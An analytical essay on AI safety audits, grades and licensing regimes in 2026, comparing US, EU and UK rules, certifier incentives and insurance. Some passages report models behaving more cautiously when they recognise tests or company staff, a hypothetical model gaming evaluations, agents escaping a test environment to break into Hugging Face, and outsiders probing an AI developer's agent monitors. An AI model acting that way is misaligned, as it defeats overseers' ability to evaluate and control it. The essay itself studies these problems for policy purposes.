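In a hypothetical example, auditors give a model called Plover a level 1 audit in March. Plover refuses every request for help with a cyberattack during three weeks of tests, and the auditors report no problems. In November, another team completes a level 2 audit. The team confirms that the developer followed its release rules, but finds that Plover helps with attacks in 4% of very long conversations and that one large customer has a version without the usual filters.

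A buyer should prefer the November report because it describes the same model in more detail and identifies problems that the buyer can avoid or ask the developer to fix. The developer may prefer the March report, which was cheaper and looks better in an advertisement. If customers and regulators punish bad findings but not shallow audits, the developer has little reason to pay for a more thorough one.

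The March result is also weak evidence of safety, because Plover may have recognised the tests or the people running them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment by the nonprofit Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.

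It is harder to choose between Plover and a rival model, Dunlin, which has only a clean level 1 report. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and a level 1 audit finds it in one flawed model out of five, while a level 2 audit finds it in four out of five. The table shows the expected results for 100 models if auditors never raise a false alarm.

| Audit | Flawed models with a clean report | Sound models with a clean report | Chance that a model with a clean report is flawed |
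|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Level 2 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Dunlin's clean report lowers the chance that it has a serious flaw only from 50% to 44%. If nobody can fix or work around Plover's flaws, Dunlin is still the safer choice, because Plover's flaws are certain. But if the developer repairs them, Plover may well be safer, since any serious flaw in Dunlin would go unrepaired because nobody has found it. A regulator can require a level 2 audit of Dunlin before comparing the two, so that Plover's developer is not at a disadvantage for having allowed a more thorough audit.

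Dunlin would look better than Plover on a label that showed only the findings, but worse on one that showed only the level. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions, level and conclusions. A short label could use words instead of a number. For example, few buyers would mistake "No serious problems found in three weeks of outside testing. Company practices not checked." for a high safety grade.

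A scheme that also graded safety could require at least a level 2 audit for an A, much as American hospitals with poor safety scores cannot get five stars. Developers who wanted an A would then have to accept closer scrutiny, and Dunlin could not get one for passing an easy test.

### Audits in 2026

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some very recent assessments of AI systems had reached level 1. Two later investigations looked further inside a company, but they do not fit neatly on the scale.

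In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems by outsiders with access similar to an employee's. It combined the inside access expected at level 2 or above with the short duration and narrow scope of level 1, so a single level would have described it badly.

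In July and August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

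The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

Closer access may make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. But he warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules on independence as access increases, and at level 3 would require somebody other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

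## Approval rules for frontier AI at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The US government has nevertheless forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch. An auditor who finds a serious flaw in a model can report it but cannot keep the model off the market.

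### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Official US policy is voluntary for developers. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order bars using this part of it to create compulsory licensing.

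Ten days later the government used a different power to block two models. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days.

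A licence requirement is a form of binary approval, but the government imposed this one after the models were on sale and without publishing a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not say what Anthropic had changed to make the models safe. Other developers therefore knew the government could stop a model but didn't know what safety work would have prevented the restrictions.

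The legal basis was also doubtful. Rasser notes that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether export law applies. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Just Security had argued that a mandatory permit system without backing from Congress would quickly fail in court, but the government kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days without needing to win a lawsuit.

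OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

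In early August the administration completed the voluntary framework called for by the June order but declined to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined those terms. The government wants to see models that are nearly ready to launch. It would hold them in high-security environments during the review and limit access by the developer's employees. That would restrict the developer's internal use of a model, which a requirement for approval before release does not do.

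Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does. That description seems fair, since OpenAI changed its launch plans and waited for permission. But licensing normally involves a known standard and a way to appeal, and neither is visible here. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in October, lists basic facts that are still unknown, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

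US policy is formally voluntary, but in practice the government has refused, delayed and permitted releases. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball presents the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

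### Selected users first

For 12 days, GPT-5.6 was available only on a limited basis. Staged access like this gives regulators an option between approving and rejecting a model, which is useful when they do not yet know how dangerous it is.

Suppose a model would be worth $1.5 billion to its users before something better replaces it, but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $20 billion of damage after a public release. Approving it would lose $0.5 billion on average (1.5 − 0.1 × 20), so a regulator that can only approve or reject the model should reject it, even though it probably has no such flaw.

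Now suppose the regulator lets 50 vetted companies use the model for a month first. The delay cuts the model's value to $1.3 billion. If the flaw exists, the companies have an 80% chance of finding it, and if they do, the regulator keeps the model off the market. That leaves a 2% chance of disaster, and the average result is a gain of about $0.8 billion (0.92 × 1.3 − 0.02 × 20). The calculation assumes that the trial month does no harm, which depends on the 50 companies keeping the model secure.

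Staged access can reduce harm even if nobody finds a flaw in the model. The June order is partly meant to give trusted partners time to strengthen critical infrastructure. If a model is good at hacking, a hospital or power company with early access can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get the same tool, which makes the later public release less dangerous.

Staged access also gives a developer a reason to fix problems quickly, because the developer misses most of its sales until general release. Provisional approval of a medicine weakens the company's reason to finish trials quickly, because it can already sell the drug. After general release, however, staged access rewards extra safety no more than any other pass mark does.

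Whoever chooses the first users has considerable power. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access before an election and secretly denies it to the other. Early access could also be worth a lot of money to a bank or software company whose competitor is denied it. Published criteria for trusted partners would make favouritism easier to spot.

### What existing laws require

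California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information. None of the three states requires approval or awards a grade, so a developer with weak safeguards can go on selling its model if it makes the required disclosures and keeps its own promises.

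The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

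In the EU, a developer can launch a model without waiting for the AI Office's permission. The rules are more like those for toasters, which a manufacturer can sell until an authority finds something wrong, than those for medicines. The system mixes grades with binary decisions, because the hazard level determines which developers have the heaviest duties, and regulators can issue a yes-or-no order if a developer neglects them.

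Companies set some of the finer hazard levels themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in how the country deals with AI risks. They include legal powers to get access to models, safety evidence before release, a "power to stop", and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because people can keep using their copies even if the developer changes its mind. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, cannot create any of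 these powers itself.

A duty to get approval and a power to stop are both binary, but only the duty to get approval keeps a model off the market while the regulator decides. If the regulator only has a power to stop, the model stays on sale until the regulator acts. A developer therefore has much more reason to volunteer evidence under an approval rule, because withholding it won't get the model to market.

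### Who would have the power to block

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about that power. In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They would cover biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought stricter rules might be needed later.

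The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this proposal to US aircraft certification and contrasts it with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier. Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a release. A bad result would affect the developer only if customers, courts or politicians acted on it, so the plan would create the same sort of incentive as a grade but give buyers something harder to read. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* again called for public institutions to evaluate models before release. It also promised proposals for "pacing the frontier", with government intervention to change developers' incentives.

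Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides outside testing and resident evaluators, he proposes that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals would move the yes-or-no decision to a stage when a dangerous model might not exist yet, and would also cover internal use.

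The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, combines disclosure, audits and an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. The bill would also override some state laws on AI development, but states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Sexton, a licensed private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The MONITOR Act would require that decision.

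Sexton's own plan would make vetting compulsory and bar any model that fails. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first. Decisions to release or block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Either a government agency or licensed private auditors could run the vetting.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 outline for a common government hazard scale, relies more on tiers. The US standards agency, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write and publish the scale within six months, modelling it on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Examiners would work inside the developers, much as federal inspectors do at large banks and nuclear plants, to check that each company had the safeguards its level required. The outline also notes that the Pentagon stations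 staff in weapons factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Governments could then begin by asking for more information or further tests, go on to require safeguards, monitoring or conditions on release, and finally restrict a developer's access to resources such as computing power. Microsoft wants similar graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. A regulator with these options could respond to a minor problem without banning the model, which would make its threats more believable. But a developer might bargain for the mildest measure each time.

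### Tiers for danger, but no public safety grade

The table sorts these rules and proposals by what they would allow a government to do.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Official policy | Tiered by hazard | Two hazard classes, with voluntary review for the higher one |
| US practice since June 2026 | Practice | Mixed | Release blocked, limited to selected users, or open to all |
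| California, New York and Illinois | Law | Neither | Disclosure without approval |
| EU AI Act | Law | Mixed | Heavier duties for systemic risk, with a power to restrict or withdraw |
| UK committee's "power to stop" | Recommendation | Binary | A model can continue or must stop |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Binary | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Mixed | Duties depend partly on size, with emergency orders |
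| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Binary | Compulsory tests and a power to block |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | Neither | Evaluation without a power to block |
| Third Way's plan | Proposal | Mixed | Compulsory vetting and staged access |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposal | Tiered by hazard | Required safeguards rise with the hazard level |
| Microsoft's plan | Proposal | Mixed | Compulsory tests followed by graduated measures |

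None of these rules has a public safety grade as a main feature. Their tiers measure how dangerous a model could be, how many people may use it, or how firmly the government should respond. China has also shown interest in hazard levels, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, its cybersecurity standards committee, has an appendix on how to grade AI risks.

Hazard levels still affect incentives. In effect, they set stricter minimum standards for more dangerous models. A developer can move to a lower level by removing dangerous abilities, for instance by leaving virology papers out of the training data, which may make the model safer in a way that users cannot easily undo. But better safeguards do not lower the level, so a developer that barely complies would look the same to a customer as one at the same level that far exceeds the requirements.

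### Secret criteria, delay and capture

The secrecy of the American framework has drawn complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. It is the central complaint in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours binding rules, wrote in a public post quoted by Nolan that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

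Regulators have good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass a published test, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. But a regulator could still announce which dangers it tests for, how much risk it will accept and why it refused a model, without releasing the prompts. Developers who do not know the standard may spend money on the wrong safeguards, or on lobbying.

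The second common objection is delay. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while a government agency can take years to decide. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had already used for years. A 30-day limit like the one in the executive order would prevent such long delays, although drug reviewers' experience suggests that deadlines can lead to hurried approvals. GPT-5.6's 12-day wait shows that a review can be quick, but it doesn't tell us whether that review was thorough.

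More staff would improve both speed and quality. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency that tests models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million. Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for a moderately deep audit is $1 million. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would pay for no more than 15 audits a year.

Capture is harder to fix with money. An industry may come to control its regulator, or politicians may use the regulator against companies they dislike. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory "choke point" will become a political tool for whoever inherits it, and suggests that developers voluntarily show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release. The June withdrawal gives some support to this warning, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and observers could not tell whether the government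 was responding to a safety problem or punishing the company.

Rasser draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. One company's unverified claim about a competitor led to a worldwide shutdown, which is close to regulatory capture, and it happened without a licensing law. Voluntary testing, in place since 2024, did not prevent it. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create a review agency with proportionate emergency powers and protection from political and commercial pressure. The Institute for Law & AI also sees the lack of due process for the affected company as a reason to legislate.

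This reply is persuasive but incomplete. A government that can already block models through export controls keeps that power if Congress refuses to write better rules. But a new law would restrain the government only if it also limited the old powers or subjected them to the same checks. Conner proposes that any order restricting a model, whatever its legal basis, should require public disclosure, that the company should be able to challenge it in court, and that perhaps Congress should be able to overrule it.

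Smaller companies have another worry about capture. Nolan reports that open-weight models appear to be outside the American framework. Their makers avoid the review, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Anthropic's size limits would spare small developers the cost of compulsory testing, but could likewise make larger developers' models seem government-approved unless small developers could volunteer for testing. Even then, a fee that is trivial for OpenAI could be too high for a small laboratory.

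## Who would act on an AI safety grade, and what it could measure

A grade can make AI safer only if somebody the developer depends on acts on it, and nobody should act on it unless it measures safety reasonably well.

### Customers, insurers and investors

Businesses that use AI have a direct reason to care about its safety, because their contracts give them little protection. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, a newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all limit their liability to 12 months of fees under their standard terms and offer no performance warranties. A company that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million through its mistakes would recover $200,000 at most. A safety grade could help the company choose a reliable model beforehand.

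Some companies already pay for a certificate. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced AIUC-1, a certificate for products built around AI agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it involves more than 50 requirements, an annual audit and new technical tests every quarter. KPMG (2026) earned the certificate for its agent platform after more than 900 tests. Demand is still uncertain. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified would be that buyers were asking for it.

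Consumers' response is harder to predict. Diners in Los Angeles saw the letter at the restaurant door, but the AI grades described earlier don't appear where people choose a chatbot. Staff might also respond, since developers compete for researchers, but employees usually know more about their company's safety work than they could learn from a letter grade.

Governments can give AI companies a financial reason to make their systems safer through what they buy. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions that California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits too, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence. If a government bought only models graded B or better, B would become the pass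 mark for those contracts, as a credit rating of BBB− is for the bonds some pension funds buy.

Insurers could in principle charge less for safer systems. Fortune (2025) quotes AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist arguing that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can require particular precautions. But according to Insurance Thought Leadership, in most of the market a technology company can add AI to a standard liability policy without anyone evaluating how its model behaves, and the insurer sets the price by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Similar companies would therefore pay about the same whether or not their models were safe.

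Other insurers are pulling back. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard clauses, dated January 2026, that insurers can add to business policies. One removes cover for injuries and property damage involving generative AI. In July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use such clauses, though one expert expected rapid adoption. A blanket exclusion does not reward safety, but because the clauses are optional, an insurer could leave them out for customers whose AI has a good certificate. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to build a proper market for AI insurance.

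Investors also have a financial reason to want evidence of safety. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of a catastrophe that could exceed what insurers can cover. But shareholders' incentive is limited because they cannot lose more than they invested, however many people a disaster harms.

### Harm that customers do not bear

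All these groups care mainly about their own losses. A hospital will pay more for a model that doesn't misread prescriptions. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid, because the hospital would bear only a small part of the damage.

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that costs $20 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. Customers bear 5% of that harm. The model's grade is perfectly accurate, every customer understands it, and customers will pay exactly what extra safety is worth to them. The developer is considering four safeguards.

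| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | What customers would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters for dangerous requests | $1m | $60m | $3m |
| Monitoring of suspicious accounts | $4m | $50m | $2.5m |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | $20m | $40m | $2m |
| Human review of all borderline requests | $45m | $30m | $1.5m |

The first three safeguards are worth having, because together they cost $25 million and prevent $150 million of harm. But the developer adds only the filters, because customers would pay less for each of the others than it costs. Even with perfect information, customers would pay only a twentieth of each safeguard's value to society.

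An incentive one-twentieth the right size can still prevent more than one-twentieth of the harm that the full incentive would, because cheap safeguards are worth adding even for a small reward. The filters alone prevent $60 million of harm, or 40% of what all three worthwhile safeguards would prevent. A regulator that made the first three safeguards a condition of sale would get all of them, provided the model earned enough to cover their cost.

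The 5% is only an assumption, and the customer's real share of the harm depends on the danger. If an agent deletes a customer's files, that customer bears nearly all the harm, so a reliability grade could work well. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the customer's share is close to zero.

### Attaching the rest to the grade

Supporters of grades can reply that the law could supply the missing incentive. If courts made the developer pay for half the harm to outsiders, it would face 52.5% of the total harm, counting what customers already pay for. Removing the dangerous training data would then be worth $21 million to it, slightly more than the removal costs. The developer would add all three worthwhile safeguards and still skip the fourth, which would be worth less than $16 million to it.

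Insurance can serve the same purpose only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers at most $1 billion would bear a twentieth of a $20 billion disaster, so its discount for a safer model would be as small as the extra that customers would pay. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, thinks the industry can absorb one company's AI failure but not a flaw in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

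A grade worth more money is also more tempting to inflate. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million tuning its model to the certifier's tests and get the same credit as for removing the dangerous training data. When only customers respond to the grade, that credit is worth $2 million, so tuning to the tests would lose the developer $3 million. If purchasing rules and insurance discounts raise the credit's value to the full $40 million, the developer would gain $20 million by removing the data and $35 million by tuning to the tests.

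A discount or purchasing rule rewards a developer for improving whatever the certifier measures, even if its models become no safer. Liability for actual harm rewards safety itself when lawsuits work, because a developer that has only improved its test scores still has to pay when an attack happens. But victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer.

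### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to in one scenario described earlier, can get a better grade than it deserves. It could even outrank a safer model. For example, a hypothetical model called Tern misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is also 5%. Another, Egret, misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, so its measured rate is 2%. Egret gets the better grade although it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks. A regulator that approved only models with measured rates below 4% would allow Egret to be sold but not Tern.

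More tests of the same kind would measure Egret's 2% more precisely but would not bring it any closer to 10%. Evaluators would instead have to compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use, which they can see only after release or if the developer shares records of its internal use.

Even without this problem, AI safety is hard to measure. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Insurance Thought Leadership contrasts AI scores with weather station readings, which some insurance policies use to trigger automatic payouts. Anybody can check the reading, whereas how often a model makes things up depends on the questions, the evaluator, the model version and what the customer uses it for.

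### Grades that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If a developer updated its model every month, an annual audit would examine one of the year's 12 versions, and quarterly tests would examine four. Tests also become less reliable once a developer has seen the questions, because it can train its next model on them, and that model may be only a few months away.

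Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model continuously.

Grades have an advantage when the evidence about a model gets old, because a certifier can lower the grade by a step. This penalty encourages the developer to arrange a new test. With binary approval, a licensing authority must either let a changed model stay on sale under an old approval or withdraw a product that may be safe.

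### One cut-off or several

Test scores also contain random errors. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models whose true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each result can be up to four points too high or too low, and every error in that range is equally likely.

Under binary approval, a model needs 60 points to go on sale, and permission to sell is worth $600 million. Under a grading scheme, the cut-offs are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, and each step up is worth $100 million. A scoring error can change the outcome only for a model within four points of a cut-off, and on average it does so for one in four of those models.

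| | One pass mark | Six cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Models within four points of a cut-off | 8 | 48 |
| Models that get the wrong result | 2 | 12 |
| Value of each wrong result | $600m | $100m |
| Total value of wrong results | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |

The grading scheme makes six times as many mistakes as the pass mark, but each matters a sixth as much, so the totals are equal. Each of the pass mark's two mistakes is more serious for the company involved, and one of them puts a model on sale that should have failed. If the regulator required 64 points instead of 60, no model with a true score below 60 would pass, but the regulator would turn away about four acceptable models instead of one.

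It could also retest the close cases. At $300,000 each, the low estimate for the lightest kind of audit, the eight retests needed with a single cut-off would cost $2.4 million, and the 48 needed with tiered grades would cost $14.4 million. The single cut-off would probably require more than eight, because developers would aim for the pass mark.

Random error has one useful side effect, which is that it gives developers a reason to aim above the pass mark. If the test were exact, a developer could stop at 60. With random error, a developer with a true score of 61 would fail three times in eight. With $600 million at stake, it has a strong reason to reach 64, where it is certain to pass.

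Random error distorts grades more often than approvals, but its effect on approvals is more severe. A regulator can protect a single cut-off from this error with less effort than several. Neither retesting nor a modest safety margin would help much with a model like Egret, whose error is always in the same direction.

### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Several American states have considered letting private organisations certify AI systems. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the advocacy group Fathom describes the model it has promoted. The government sets safety standards and licenses expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems meet the standards. Developers choose whether to take part, and those that do gain a trusted certificate and a clearer legal position.

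An early version of the bill would have protected certified companies from some liability in return for meeting a higher standard of care, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Such protection can remove the incentive that liability provides. Suppose the certificate requires the filters and account monitoring from the earlier example, and certified developers become immune from lawsuits. A developer that would otherwise have spent $20 million on cleaning its training data no longer has a reason to, because only the customers' $2 million is left. The certificate would then limit how much safety the developer provides.

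The July version of California's SB 813 had two tiers, a minimum standard based on state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). This was close to a minimum plus grades, with one voluntary grade above the minimum. The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September has neither tier.

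The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire a certifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer with a good audit can therefore still lose in court, so it keeps most of its incentive to do more than the auditor asked.

A companion law, AB 1405, will create a state registry of AI auditors and bar unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

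The table gives the status of these and similar measures. It also draws on Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a Fathom announcement about Connecticut, and a bill published by the Minnesota Legislature.

| Place | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| California | Law | Criteria for certifiers by January 2028 and a registry of auditors by January 2029 |
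| Illinois | Law | Compulsory annual audits of large frontier developers |
| Virginia | Law | A study of how to license certifiers |
| Connecticut | Passed by the legislature | A voluntary pilot programme |
| Minnesota | Bill | Licences for certifiers |
| US Congress | Discussion draft | Compulsory audits twice a year by licensed certifiers |

Illinois and the federal draft use private bodies to check compliance with the law, so their audits are closer to inspections than to grades. California's timetable is also slow by the industry's standards.

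### Certifiers with only a few clients

Rating shopping is a particular danger in frontier AI because there are few developers. If a certifier has two clients who pay equal fees, it loses half its income when one leaves. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so it can risk offending one.

SB 813 lets certifiers charge the companies they assess, but bans fees that depend on the result. The ban rules out open bribes, but a disappointed developer can still hire a different certifier the next year, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. California can suspend or remove a certifier that misrepresents its findings or has a serious conflict of interest, but the state would first have to detect the problem.

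The Transparency Coalition points out that reputation can discipline auditors, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The threat of collapse is powerful, but it did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

Even nonprofit investigators can depend on the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. An investigator that needs such credits may find it hard to start an inquiry the developer doesn't want, though the funding does not show that METR softened its findings.

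AIUC combines several roles that regulators usually try to separate. It writes the AIUC-1 requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that their company would lose money on claims if it certified unsafe agents. That financial risk is a better safeguard than reputation alone, but it covers only harm that the policies pay for.

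The voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves even more room to shop for assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence means. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI assessments and was the first auditor AIUC accredited, so it might gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

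For now, a shortage of auditors may limit shopping for lenient ones, because a developer with only two or three qualified choices cannot easily find one. In a letter quoted by the California committee, business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. But new firms will enter the market, and promising an easy audit may be the quickest way for an unknown firm to win one of the few clients.

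Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government grants or a shared fund, so that they do not depend on any one developer for money. Because there are so few developers, a regulator could also assign each one a certifier and change the assignments every few years. Developers could then not shop around for a certifier, but certifiers would have less reason to compete on quality.
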